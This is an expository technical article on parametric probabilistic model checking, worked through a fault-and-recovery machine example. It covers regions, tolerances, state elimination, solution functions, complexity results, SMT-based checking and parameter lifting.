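# Parametric probabilistic model checking: how far a model's probabilities can vary before a guarantee fails

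## Markov models with unknown probabilities

Parametric probabilistic model checking is a family of methods for proving statements about random systems when some of the probabilities are unknown. Ordinary probabilistic model checking takes a mathematical model in which every probability is a fixed number and determines whether a statement such as "the chance of ever reaching a crash state is at most 2%" is true of that model. The parametric version replaces some of the numbers with symbols and finds the values of those symbols for which the statement is true. Much of the demand comes from reliability engineering, where a designer may need a bound on the chance of system failure before anyone knows how often the components fail. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) begin their survey of the field, *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, with a circuit built of unreliable logic gates and ask which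 gate failure rates leave at least 70% of the outputs correct.

### A machine that faults and recovers

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. For example, a machine might be working, in a fault, finished or crashed. When working, it develops a fault with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes its job. When in a fault, it returns to work with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes. Once finished or crashed, it stays that way.

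A reachability bound limits the probability of ever getting from the start to some set of target states. For the machine, the target is the crash and the limit is 0.02. A model checker finds the probability by solving one linear equation per state. If w is the probability of an eventual crash when the machine is at work, and f is the probability when it is in a fault, then w = 0.1f, because a working machine can crash only after a fault, and f = 0.9w + 0.1. The solution is w = 0.01/0.91, or about 0.0110, which is little more than half the limit, so the guarantee holds. Model checkers can also check bounds on the probability of reaching the target within a given number of steps, or on the expected cost of reaching it.

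A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain to systems that involve decisions as well as chance. Some of its states offer a choice of actions, each with its own transition probabilities. For example, an operator who finds the machine in a fault might choose between a quick restart and a full repair, which have different odds of recovery. A policy is a rule for making these choices, and fixing a policy turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain. A bound on an MDP must therefore specify which policies it covers. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) calls a property angelic if at least one policy achieves it and demonic if it holds under every policy, as in "safe whatever the operator does".

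With either kind of model, the proof applies only to the model. According to the manual of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, the user builds a precise mathematical model and writes the properties in a formal logic, and the tool analyses them against the model. This procedure does not check the model against the real machine. If the machine recovers from 80% of its faults rather than 90%, the crash probability is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.0217, and the guarantee fails even though the proof contains no mistake. If faults are instead twice as common as in the model, the crash probability is about 0.0244.

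Junges and colleagues use a die to show that changing a model's probabilities can break a guarantee. An algorithm by Knuth and Yao imitates a six-sided die by flipping a coin repeatedly. Suppose the specification requires the probability of a "two" to exceed 3/20. With a fair coin, the probability is 1/6, which meets the requirement. If the same algorithm alternates between two unfair coins, whose probabilities of heads are 2/5 and 7/10, the probability of a "two" drops to 1/10, which does not.

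Probabilities in real systems are seldom known as precisely as those of a fair coin. Junges notes in his web overview, *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, that modellers often take them from expert estimates or learn them from data. Typical examples are component failure rates and packet loss rates in a network.

### Parameters and regions

In a parametric Markov chain (pMC), transition probabilities are expressions over symbols, called parameters, instead of fixed numbers. For the machine, let x be the probability of a fault and y the probability of recovery. The transitions out of the work state then have probabilities x and 1−x, and those out of the fault state have probabilities y and 1−y. An instantiation assigns a number to every parameter, which yields an ordinary chain. The nominal values are x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, for which the calculation above proved the guarantee. Parametric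 MDPs (pMDPs) work the same way. Jansen and colleagues allow any polynomial as a transition probability, but according to Junges and colleagues, most published models need nothing more complex than a parameter and its complement.

The same parameter may occur at several states. For example, if a machine has two pumps from the same factory, a modeller can give both the same unknown failure probability. This creates trade-offs, since a high value of the parameter may help at one state and hurt at another. An interval Markov chain cannot require states to share a value, because its transitions carry ranges of probability chosen independently at each state.

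According to the PRISM manual page *Parametric Model Checking*, parameters in PRISM's modelling language may describe only probabilities or rates. They may not occur in guards, which determine when a step is possible, or in updates, which determine where it leads. Varying a parameter changes how likely a step is, but not the list of possible steps.

A region is a set of instantiations. It is usually a box, which gives each parameter a lower and an upper bound, such as 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 and 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. The formal definition allows any set that polynomial inequalities can describe, including discs, triangles and sets made of separate pieces.

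A region is well-defined if, at every instantiation in it, all transition probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and those leaving each state sum to 1. A region that lets a coin's probability of heads reach 6/5 is not well-defined. A well-defined region is graph-preserving if, throughout it, every transition in the model has positive probability and no new transitions appear. For the machine, this means that x and y both lie strictly between 0 and 1.

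The extra condition is needed because the probability of a crash can jump at the edge of the parameter range. When x = 1, the machine never finishes and always runs into another fault. It is then certain to crash eventually for any y below 1, even 0.999999, but never crashes at y = 1. Calculations at neighbouring values of y would not reveal this jump from 1 to 0. Junges and colleagues point out that inside a graph-preserving region, either every instantiation reaches the target with certainty or none does, and a search of the graph determines which. This matters for expected costs, which they count as infinite whenever the system might miss the target.

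Given a property, a region is accepting if the property holds everywhere in it and rejecting if it holds nowhere. For the machine and its limit of 0.02:

- The box 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.13, 0.87 ≤ y ≤ 0.95 is accepting. Its worst corner has a crash probability of 0.0191.
- The box 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.3, 0.7 ≤ y ≤ 0.8 is rejecting. Even its best corner gives 0.0476.

A region that is not settled either way is called inconclusive, which can mean two things. The region may contain both good and bad instantiations, which is how Jansen and colleagues use the term (Junges and colleagues call such a region inconsistent). Or the region may be accepting, but the method is too coarse to show it. In the second case, a finer method or smaller boxes can still establish the guarantee.

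### Four questions

D[v] denotes the ordinary Markov chain that an instantiation v produces, R denotes a region, and φ denotes the property. Most work on parametric models addresses one of four questions. The answers below are for the machine, where φ is "crash probability at most 0.02" and R is the box 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 0.95.

- Feasibility: is there at least one v in R for which D[v] satisfies φ? Yes, because the nominal values lie in the box.
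- Verification: does D[v] satisfy φ for every v in R? No. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.8 the crash probability is 0.0476.
- Partitioning: which v in R satisfy φ and which do not? A curve cuts the box in two, with about 65% of the area on the safe side.
- Optimisation: which v in R gives the lowest or the highest probability? The lowest is 0.0026, at x = 0.05 and y = 0.95, and the highest is the 0.0476 at the opposite corner.

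Whether to ask about feasibility or verification depends on who controls the parameters. Feasibility is relevant when a designer can set them, as with the bias of a coin flip in a randomised algorithm, an example from Junges's overview. Nobody can set the true fault rate of an existing machine, so a guarantee about it needs verification. Verification can also be treated as a feasibility question about violations, because the property holds throughout R exactly when no instantiation in R violates it.

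A "no" to the verification question means only that R is not accepting. R could still be either rejecting or mixed, and to find out which, one has to run verification again on the negated property.

Testing many instantiations does not verify a whole region, because each run checks one point and the region contains infinitely many. When PRISM checks whether a property is true across a region, it evaluates the edges of the box and a few random points, five by default, and the manual describes the resulting truth values as approximate. For the machine, checking the corners is enough because the crash probability always rises with x and always falls with y. In a model where raising a parameter increases the probability at some values and decreases it at others, the worst value could lie somewhere in the middle of the box.

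Exact partitioning finds the dividing curve. Approximate partitioning fills most of the region with accepting and rejecting rectangles and leaves a strip along the curve undecided. The user sets the share of the region's volume that the rectangles must cover. Jansen and colleagues show a map with 95% coverage for a two-coin version of the die.

For "at most" or "at least" bounds, feasibility is in general as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. For Markov chains with a fixed number of parameters, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Jansen and colleagues report both results and give the first as the reason to look for heuristics.

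### Tolerance

The tolerance of a guarantee is the largest distance from the nominal values, in a stated measure, within which the guarantee is sure to hold. Depending on the measure, the instantiations within a given distance form a square, a disc or an elongated box. As these shapes grow outwards from the same nominal point, they reach the failure curve at different places.

For the machine, keeping x and y as symbols in the two equations for w and f gives a crash probability of x(1−y)/(1−xy). Calculating the probability for particular values of x and y then takes only arithmetic.

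| What may vary | Largest safe change (rounded down) | Where the crash probability reaches 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0.069 | x = 0.169, y = 0.9 |
| y alone | 0.083 | x = 0.1, y = 0.816 |
| both, each by up to the same amount (square) | 0.033 | x = 0.133, y = 0.867 |
| both, by straight-line distance (disc) | 0.046 | x = 0.135, y = 0.869 |
| both, each by up to the same percentage of its nominal value (elongated box) | 7.6% | x = 0.108, y = 0.831 |

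The drop from 0.069 to 0.033 matters most. Varying one parameter at a time, with the other held at its nominal value, gives a margin roughly twice as large as the one that holds when both are off at once.

The last row also shows why two tolerances may not be comparable. The instantiation x = 0.13, y = 0.87 lies inside the square but well outside the percentage box, since x is 30% above its nominal value. The instantiation x = 0.105, y = 0.84 lies inside the percentage box but outside the square. Both instantiations meet the limit.

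All five figures are conservative because they measure distance in every direction, although only changes in some directions can break the guarantee. For example, at x = 0.5 and y = 0.99 the machine faults five times as often as in the nominal model, but its crash probability is 0.0099, which is lower than the nominal value. The guarantee always holds within a tolerance and may still hold beyond it.

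Readers can misjudge the size of a region if a paper doesn't say precisely how it measures deviation. Jansen and colleagues describe coins that are fair "up to a possible deviation of 1/10" and let each coin's probability of heads range from 0.45 to 0.55. A reader who took 1/10 as an absolute deviation would use 0.4 to 0.6, which gives a region with four times the area. Even the smaller region is too large to guarantee that the die shows a "two" with probability at least 0.15. If the coin flipped first has heads probability 0.45 and the other coin 0.55, their formula gives a "two" with probability 0.148.

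### How the methods developed

Junges and colleagues trace the field to Daws, who in 2004 treated transition probabilities as letters of an alphabet, described all the routes to the target with a regular expression, and evaluated the expression to get a formula in the parameters. Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang improved on this by simplifying at every step instead of at the end. Their method went into PARAM, a dedicated tool for parametric models that appeared in 2010. PRISM, first released in 2001, re-implemented PARAM's techniques. According to its news page, parametric model checking was in a development version in November 2013 and a beta release in May 2014. PROPhESY followed in 2015 with automated maps of the parameter space, and now relies on Storm, a model checker presented in 2017, for much of its computation. Reviewers of an early paper by Jansen and colleagues had called parameter synthesis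 a fun problem "unlikely to ever result in practical advancements", but the group's 2022 survey describes models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. The largest parameter counts in the survey come from feasibility problems. For verification with parameter lifting, the most successful technique it describes, the survey puts the practical limit at roughly 15 parameters unless shared parameters have little influence on the result.

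## The exact formula and what it costs to compute

The expression x(1−y)/(1−xy) for the machine's crash probability is a solution function, a formula in the parameters that equals the probability of interest at every graph-preserving instantiation. For reachability probabilities and expected costs, the solution function is always a rational function, that is, one polynomial divided by another. The border between safe and unsafe values can then be written as a curve. It is hard to get the formula for a model with more than a few states, and to prove something about a whole region once the formula has thousands of terms.

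### Removing states one at a time

The usual method, state elimination, removes states from a chain without changing the probability of reaching the target. In the machine, only the fault state lies between the start and the two endings.

1. Bypass the fault state. A working machine enters a fault with probability x. From there it returns to work with probability y and crashes with probability 1−y. Two direct transitions can replace these two-step routes: one from work back to work, with probability xy, and one from work to the crash, with probability x(1−y). The fault state is now unreachable and drops out. The transition from work to finished keeps its probability of 1−x.
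2. Remove the self-loop. The work state now leads back to itself with probability xy. As long as xy is below 1, the machine cannot stay in this loop forever, so all that matters is how the remaining probability divides between the two endings. Dividing both by 1−xy gives x(1−y)/(1−xy) for the crash and (1−x)/(1−xy) for finishing.

The remaining chain takes a single step, and the label on its crash transition is the solution function. The division in this function sums the probabilities of infinitely many possible histories. The machine crashes in its first fault with probability x(1−y), in its second with probability xy·x(1−y), and so on. At the nominal values these terms are 0.01, 0.0009, 0.000081 and so on. They sum to 0.0110, which matches the result from the two equations for w and f.

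Larger chains need the same two operations repeatedly. The algorithm that Junges and colleagues give picks an intermediate state s and removes its self-loop if it has one. Then, for every state a that leads to s and every state b that s leads to, it adds the product of the probabilities of a→s and s→b to the probability of a→b. After that, it deletes s. When no intermediate states remain, it removes any self-loop at the start and adds up the probabilities of the transitions into the target. The algorithm computes expected costs similarly, but it also has to pass on the cost that a run would have collected in the deleted state.

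Solving the equations gives the same result as state elimination. With symbols, the equations are w = xf and f = yw + (1−y). Substituting the expression for f into the equation for w gives w = xyw + x(1−y), which corresponds to the bypass. Solving for w then means dividing by 1−xy, which corresponds to removing the self-loop. State elimination is therefore a form of Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving linear equations by removing one unknown at a time, but with polynomials in place of numbers. Junges and colleagues see no elementary advantage in either method. In practice, a standard equation solver finds the probability from every state, whereas state elimination needs only the probability from the start and can discard everything else along the way.

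The equations also limit how complicated the formula can be. By Cramer's rule, each unknown in a linear system is one determinant divided by another. For the machine, the numerator is x(1−y) and the denominator is 1−xy. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, use this rule to show that if a model gives n equations whose coefficients have degree at most d, the numerator and denominator each have degree at most n·d. The machine has two equations with coefficients of degree at most 1, so the limit is 2, which is the degree of its formula.

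PRISM computes such formulas automatically. In its modelling language, the machine looks like this, with s=0 for work, 1 for fault, 2 for finished and 3 for crashed:

```
dtmc

const double x;
const double y;

module machine
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [] s=0  -> x : (s'=1) + (1-x) : (s'=2);
  [] s=1  -> y : (s'=0) + (1-y) : (s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The constants x and y have no values, which leaves them free to serve as parameters. The following command requests the probability of eventually reaching the crash state, with a range for each parameter:

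```
prism machine.pm -pf "P=? [ F s=3 ]" -param x=0.05:0.2,y=0.8:0.95
```

PRISM returns the rational function x(1−y)/(1−xy), though it may arrange the terms differently. A user could instead enter the guarantee itself, `P<=0.02 [ F s=3 ]`, and get truth values for parts of the box, but these are only approximate. The formula is exact, and anyone who needs a proof can pass it to a tool for reasoning about polynomials.

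### Reading tolerances off the formula

The guarantee requires x(1−y)/(1−xy) ≤ 0.02. Since 1−xy is positive, one can multiply both sides by it and solve for y:

y ≥ (x − 0.02) / (0.98x)

This is the failure curve. If x is at most 0.02, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the guarantee holds for any y, because even a machine that never recovers from a fault crashes with probability only x. At x = 0.5, the machine must recover from at least 98.0% of its faults, and at x = 0.9 from at least 99.8%.

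The tolerances given earlier come from points on this curve. Setting x = 0.1 gives the lowest safe y, 0.08/0.098 or about 0.816, and setting y = 0.9 gives the highest safe x, 0.02/0.118 or about 0.169. If both may move by the same amount r, the worst case is the corner x = 0.1 + r, y = 0.9 − r. Writing a for 0.1 + r makes both x and 1−y equal to a, and the condition becomes

0.98a² + 0.02a − 0.02 ≤ 0.

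The largest a that satisfies it is (√197 − 1)/98, or about 0.133, which gives the joint tolerance of 0.033.

The joint figure is so much smaller because the crash probability is roughly x times 1−y, so increases in the two factors multiply. The crash probability can rise from its nominal value of 0.0110 by a factor of about 1.8 before the guarantee fails. If only one factor changes, x can grow by 69% or 1−y by 84%. If both grow together, each can grow by only 33%.

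The gap widens with more parameters. Suppose a job has ten stages in a row, each with its own failure probability of 0.001, and must succeed with probability at least 0.98. The probability of success is the product of the ten factors 1−xᵢ, which is 0.990 at the nominal values. Any one stage's failure probability can rise to 0.0111 without breaking the guarantee if the other nine stay at their nominal values. If all ten rise together, each can reach only 0.0020. Varying one parameter at a time therefore suggests a margin above the nominal value ten times as large as the one that holds when all ten vary together. The estimates in a model often come from the same data or the same expert, so they can be wrong in the same direction. Derivatives of the formula do not replace this calculation, because they measure the effect of small changes near the nominal values, while a tolerance depends on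 the formula's values farther away.

### Why formulas get large

Multiplying out the ten factors for the ten-stage job gives 1,024 terms. Jansen and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that some formulas are unavoidably long when written as a sum. With n parameters and only n+2 states, the shortest such sum has 2ⁿ terms, so thirty stages would need more than a billion. Hutschenreiter and colleagues constructed a similar family, which showed that Lanotte and colleagues were mistaken in claiming that one can always compute the formula in polynomial time. The claim does hold for models with a single parameter.

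In general, the time needed to compute the formula is exponential in the number of parameters but polynomial in the number of states and in the degree of the transition probabilities. Hutschenreiter and colleagues derive a bound that is a polynomial in the number of states and the degree, raised to the power k, where k is the number of parameters. For a fixed k, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by at most a constant factor. For a large model, adding a parameter increases the bound far more, because it raises the power.

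The exponential growth in the ten-stage example comes from writing the answer as a sum. The same formula has ten factors when written as a product. Storm therefore stores polynomials in partly factorised form. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, translate chains without cycles into arithmetic circuits, diagrams of additions and multiplications that can reuse an intermediate result without writing it out again. Without cycles, no self-loops arise that would require division, so the solution function is a polynomial and an arithmetic circuit can represent it.

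Cycles also make the formula grow, because they introduce fractions. Adding two fractions requires a common denominator, and if the result isn't simplified, the degrees can double at every elimination step. After twenty steps they could be a million times as large. PARAM and PRISM avoid this by cancelling common factors after each step, which requires finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. That is quick with one parameter but slow with several. When Hutschenreiter and colleagues profiled Storm on models with many parameters, it spent most of its time computing these divisors.

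They proposed fraction-free elimination as a remedy. Standard elimination replaces each entry of the equation matrix with a combination of four entries that involves a division. The fraction-free version first multiplies everything out and then divides by the pivot of the previous step, the pivot being the diagonal entry used to clear a column:

new entry = (pivot × old entry − entry in the pivot's column × entry in the pivot's row) / previous pivot

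This division is always exact, so every entry remains a polynomial and there are no common factors to search for. After m steps, the degree is at most (m+1)·d, whereas without the division it would have doubled at each step. Bareiss, whose version they use, thought the technique probably went back to Camille Jordan in the nineteenth century, but apparently nobody had tried it on parametric Markov chains.

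Fraction-free elimination helped on some models and did badly on others. Hutschenreiter and colleagues built it into Storm and ran it on a server with two Intel Xeon E5-2680 processors at 2.7 GHz, with a limit of 30 minutes. One test used artificial models in which every state can move to every other and each transition has its own parameter. With 5 states and 30 parameters, fraction-free elimination took 2.1 seconds, while Storm's two existing methods took 42 and 44 seconds. With 6 states and 42 parameters, it took 221 seconds and the existing methods ran out of time. None of the three methods finished with 7 states. On Crowds, an anonymity protocol with two parameters and 2,928 equations, the existing methods took about 6 seconds and fraction-free elimination took 21 minutes, partly because the prototype stored the full matrix even when nearly all of its entries were zero.

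Shrinking the model before elimination made a bigger difference than either approach to the algebra. The largest Crowds model in the test has 25,103 equations, and the faster of the two existing methods solved them in 140 seconds. Many of its states behave identically, and merging them (bisimulation minimisation) leaves 40 equations, which took less than a tenth of a second to solve.

The order in which a tool eliminates states also affects the size of the intermediate results. Bypassing a state with one incoming and one outgoing transition creates one shortcut, while bypassing a state with a hundred of each can create ten thousand. It therefore makes sense to eliminate the simple states first, but every elimination changes the connections and labels of the states that remain. Finding the best order is NP-hard in the related problem of turning certain finite automata into short regular expressions,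 so tools use rules of thumb. Storm can rank states by their number of incoming transitions or by the complexity of the polynomials on their transitions, and can update the ranking as it goes.

Cutting the model into pieces also keeps expressions short. Suppose the machine's fault state stands for a repair procedure with fifty states, which always ends with the machine either back at work or crashed. One can compute the probability r of getting back to work as a formula in the repair parameters. The crash probability of the whole machine is then x(1−r)/(1−xr). Substituting the formula for r would give one long expression, but one can evaluate the crash probability by calculating r first and then using its value in the short formula.

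Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, developed this idea for software systems with complex behaviour and more than a few parameters, which existing techniques handled poorly. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) describes the steps. A fragment is a group of states with one entrance and a set of exits. The method computes formulas for each fragment, assembles a smaller abstract model in which the fragments no longer appear in full, and computes the formula for that model. Together, the resulting expressions are equivalent to the single formula. Because runs may leave a fragment and return to its entrance, the method can split up a group of states that all lead to one another, which earlier methods had to treat as a unit. Jansen and colleagues report that experiments with these looser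 decompositions indicate possible speed-ups of several orders of magnitude, and more compact results.

### Sizes and times

The most detailed measurements are those of Junges and colleagues from 2019. They ran Storm on an HP BL685C G7 server with 2.1 GHz cores, with limits of one hour and 16 GB of memory. For each model they tried 18 configurations, which differed in the elimination method, the order, and whether Storm merged equivalent states first. The table covers three of their examples:

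- The NAND circuit is built from unreliable gates. Its two parameters are gate failure probabilities, and K and N determine its size.
- Herman's protocol is a method by which processes in a ring pass tokens along at random until only one token is left. The parameter is the probability of passing a token on, and the formula gives the expected time until the ring has recovered.
- The network scheduler decides which user's data packet to send next. Its parameters are the probabilities with which it randomises its decisions.

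| Model | Parameters | States | Transitions | Terms in the formula | Fastest time | Median time | Configurations that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND, K=2, N=20 | 2 | 154,942 | 239,832 | 2,106 | 15 s | 43 s | 15 of 18 |
| NAND, K=5, N=20 | 2 | 384,772 | 594,792 | 4,640 | 88 s | 245 s | 13 of 18 |
| NAND, K=5, N=30 | 2 | 1,697,732 | 2,653,937 | 10,260 | 3,031 s | – | 1 of 18 |
| Herman, 5 processes | 1 | 33 | 276 | 5 over 6 | < 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 17 of 18 |
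| Herman, 7 processes | 1 | 129 | 2,316 | 29 over 30 | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 11 of 18 |
| Herman, 9 processes | 1 | 513 | 20,196 | 151 over 152 | 114 s | 247 s | 8 of 18 |
| Network scheduler (largest) | 52 | 392 | 1,023 | 1,377 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 16 of 18 |

The state and transition counts are for the original model, before any merging. The times include computing the formula but not building the model. "29 over 30" means 29 terms in the numerator and 30 in the denominator.

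The number of states is a poor predictor of computation time. Herman's protocol with nine processes has 513 states and one parameter, but its formula took longer to compute than the formula for a NAND circuit with 384,772 states and two parameters. This is probably because the protocol's states form cycles and have about 39 outgoing transitions each. The circuit's states have between one and two, and the circuit has no cycles, so no fractions appear. The number of parameters can also be a poor predictor. The network scheduler has 52 parameters but took a tenth of a second, because the exponential bound describes the worst case, which is far from this model.

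The last column shows how much the running time depends on the configuration. For Herman's protocol with seven processes, eleven configurations finished, most of them in less than a second, while the other seven were still running after an hour. Only one configuration solved every tested model for which Junges and colleagues computed a formula. It eliminated the states with the simplest transition labels first and kept updating that order.

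Jansen and colleagues report a larger formula for win95pts, a Bayesian network (a graph of how random variables depend on one another) with 76 variables and 200 parameters placed at random. The formula has about 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds to compute, though their 2022 survey does not list the hardware used. The formula can still be used to calculate the probability at particular parameter values, but it is too long for anyone to read a failure curve off it, as one can with the machine's formula.

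### Proving a bound for a whole region

To prove that a region is accepting, one can search it for a counterexample and show that there is none. SMT solvers (short for satisfiability modulo theories) can do this for polynomials. Such a solver takes a combination of polynomial inequalities and either finds numbers that satisfy it or proves that no such numbers exist. For the machine, a counterexample is a pair of values in the box with a crash probability above 0.02. After multiplying out the fraction, this condition reads

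x − 0.98xy − 0.02 > 0.

For the box 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.13, 0.87 ≤ y ≤ 0.95, the left-hand side is at most −0.0008, so the solver finds that the inequalities have no solution, which proves the guarantee for every point in the box. For the larger box 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 0.95, it finds a solution, such as the corner x = 0.2, y = 0.8.

The method is exact and complete, so with enough time it always gives the right answer. How much time it needs depends on how hard it is to decide the existential theory of the reals, the set of all true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy these polynomial equations and inequalities". *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) proves that feasibility for "at most" and "at least" bounds is complete for this theory, which means that one can efficiently translate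 every feasibility problem into a statement of this form, and every such statement into a feasibility problem.

Translating a feasibility problem is easy, because the equations for the model, the limits of the region and the bound together already make up such a statement. The reverse translation is more surprising, since it turns algebra into a Markov chain. Jansen and colleagues demonstrate it with the inequality −2x²y + y ≥ 5. Rewriting the terms with 1−x and 1−y removes the negative coefficients, and then adding 2 to both sides and dividing by 8 gives

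(2/8)(1−x)xy + (2/8)(1−x)y + (2/8)(1−y) + (1/8)y ≥ 7/8.

The left-hand side is the probability of reaching the target in a chain whose first step chooses among four routes with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The route for (1−x)xy, for example, has three further steps with probabilities 1−x, x and y. This turns the question about a polynomial into one about an acyclic chain in which every parametric transition has a probability as simple as x or 1−x. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems of this difficulty, lists the problem for such chains with a threshold of 1/2. The problem is therefore hard even for simple models, and restricting the search to graph-preserving instantiations does not make it easier.

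Completeness means that no method for feasibility is likely to be fast on every model. The problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It may be harder, because the parameter values that solve it may be irrational numbers, which cannot be written exactly as fractions or finite decimals. The machine's joint tolerance, which contains √197, is an example of such a number.

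Verifying an "at most 0.02" guarantee means searching for parameter values that make the crash probability strictly greater than 0.02. Junges, Katoen and colleagues proved that deciding whether such values exist, known as feasibility, is NP-hard for Markov chains with strict bounds like this one. A violation is usually easy to demonstrate, because any model checker can confirm it from a single instantiation. But the NP-hardness result implies that there is no general system of short proofs that violations are absent unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Individual models can still have short proofs, as the machine does.

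The problem for Markov chains needs only polynomial time when the number of parameters is fixed. At least in theory, a guarantee with two or three uncertain probabilities is therefore much easier to analyze than one with fifty, even if it involves a very large number of states.

A solver can work with either the formula or the original equations. The formula's only variables are the parameters, while the equations also need one for every state. For the machine, the formula has two variables and the equations have four. Junges and colleagues compared both approaches using the solver Z3 with a two-minute limit. On five regions of a small NAND circuit with 178 states, the equations took between 5 and 46 seconds and the formula took less than 0.2 seconds. On six regions of Herman's protocol with seven processes, the solver settled five with the equations, in 12 to 53 seconds each, and none with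 the formula. The formula for this protocol has only one variable, but its polynomials have degrees of 28 and 30, so having fewer variables evidently does not help if the polynomials are too complicated. According to Jansen and colleagues, exact checking with a solver does not scale beyond a few parameters in either form.

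## Checking a whole region at once by parameter lifting

Parameter lifting proves a bound for every point in a box without computing a formula. It turns the parametric chain and the box into an ordinary MDP, and a standard model checker then finds the highest and lowest probability of reaching the target in that MDP. If the highest is within the limit, so is the probability at every point in the box. However, the highest probability in the MDP may exceed any that occurs in the box, and the check can then be inconclusive. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues introduced the method in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever* (2016), taking the basic idea from earlier work on continuous-time models of biochemical systems.

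### From a box to an MDP

The construction has two steps:

1. Relaxation gives each state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there. The copies keep the range of the original, but they no longer have to agree with one another.
2. Substitution allows each copy only its lowest and its highest value, and makes the decision between the two a choice of action. A state with one parameter gets two actions, and a state with k parameters gets 2ᵏ.

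In the machine, x occurs only at the work state and y only at the fault state, so there is one copy of each. A box of radius 0.03 around the nominal values lets x range from 0.07 to 0.13 and y from 0.87 to 0.93. The lifted MDP has two actions in the work state, which lead to a fault with probability 0.07 or 0.13, and two in the fault state, which lead to recovery with probability 0.87 or 0.93. That makes four policies:

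| Action at work | Action in a fault | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.07 | y = 0.93 | 0.0052 |
| x = 0.07 | y = 0.87 | 0.0097 |
| x = 0.13 | y = 0.93 | 0.0104 |
| x = 0.13 | y = 0.87 | 0.0191 |

The highest value is below the limit of 0.02, so the whole box is accepting. With a radius of 0.04, the highest value is 0.0223 and the lowest is 0.0038, so the check neither accepts nor rejects the box. A model checker can use value iteration instead of listing the policies, since their number doubles with every state that has a parameter. Value iteration starts with a probability of zero at every state except the target and repeatedly updates each state from its successors, using the action that gives the highest result.

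Checking the two ends of each range is enough because, when every copy except one is fixed, the probability of reaching the target is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the remaining copy. With y = 0.9, for example, the machine's crash probability is 0.1x/(1−0.9x). The derivative of (a+bx)/(c+dx) is (bc−ad)/(c+dx)², and its sign does not depend on x. The fraction therefore either never decreases or never increases over the range, so its highest value is at one end. Each copy in turn can be moved to an end of its range without lowering the probability. This argument fails for a parameter that occurs at several states, because multiplying the probabilities along a path can then produce squares and higher powers, but relaxation avoids the problem by giving each of those states its own copy.

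### What the bound guarantees

Junges and colleagues state the result in a form that covers most published models. Let M be the MDP that the two steps produce from a parametric chain D and a region R. Then for every instantiation v in R,

lowest probability over all policies of M ≤ probability in D[v] ≤ highest probability over all policies of M.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The region must be closed, meaning that it includes its edges. Otherwise there might be no worst instantiation.
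- It must be a box, so that the range of one parameter does not depend on the value of another. The machine's guarantee holds throughout a disc of radius 0.046, but the smallest box around this disc contains unsafe points. To verify the disc by lifting, one would have to cover it with smaller boxes.
- It must be graph-preserving.
- The chain must be locally monotone. This means that the probabilities at each state are polynomials in which no parameter has a power above one, or such polynomials divided by a common denominator of the same kind. Probabilities such as x, 1−x and xy qualify, but x² does not. The condition applies only to single transitions, so the solution function of the whole chain can still rise and fall.

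For an "at most 0.02" guarantee, the region is accepting if the highest probability in the MDP is at most 0.02, and rejecting if the lowest is above 0.02. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". Both definite answers are sound because the true probabilities lie between the two bounds. The same construction works for expected costs if the system is certain to reach the target at every point in the region.

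If each parameter occurs at only one state, as in the machine, every policy corresponds to a corner of the box and both bounds are exact. The "unknown" result at radius 0.04 therefore means that the region is mixed, since the corner x = 0.14, y = 0.86 violates the guarantee and the opposite corner satisfies it.

Checking a single box is fast even for large models. Quatmann and colleagues divided the parameter space of several models into 625 equal boxes and checked each once. For a file transfer protocol with 20,744 states, this took 51 seconds with two parameters and 71 seconds with four, or about a tenth of a second per box. They also tested the corners of the undecided boxes. In the four tests on Markov chains, between 4.2% and 40.6% of all boxes were mixed, so no method could have accepted or rejected them. Only 0.2% to 3.2% of all boxes could have been left undecided because the bound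 was too coarse.

### When one parameter occurs at several states

Lifting loses precision when states share a parameter. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain that reaches its target along a single path, whose three steps have probabilities p, 1−p and q. The probability of reaching the target is therefore p(1−p)q. In the example, p ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 and q from 0.6 to 0.7. The product p(1−p) is highest at p = 0.5, so the true maximum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175.

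In the lifted model, the first two states have separate copies of p. The worst policy sets the first copy to 0.6 and the second to 0.3, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. No instantiation produces this value, because p cannot be 0.6 and 0.3 at once. A user can often recognise such a spurious result by checking whether the policy gives each parameter the same value wherever it occurs. If it does, the policy corresponds to a real instantiation; otherwise, the violation may not be real.

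The gap between the bound and the true maximum does not always matter. In an example from Junges and colleagues, a chain with a loop has a lifted maximum of 47/60, or about 0.783, while solving the chain's equations gives a true maximum of 0.629. Lifting can prove a limit of 0.8 for this chain, but it could not prove a limit of 0.7 in one step.

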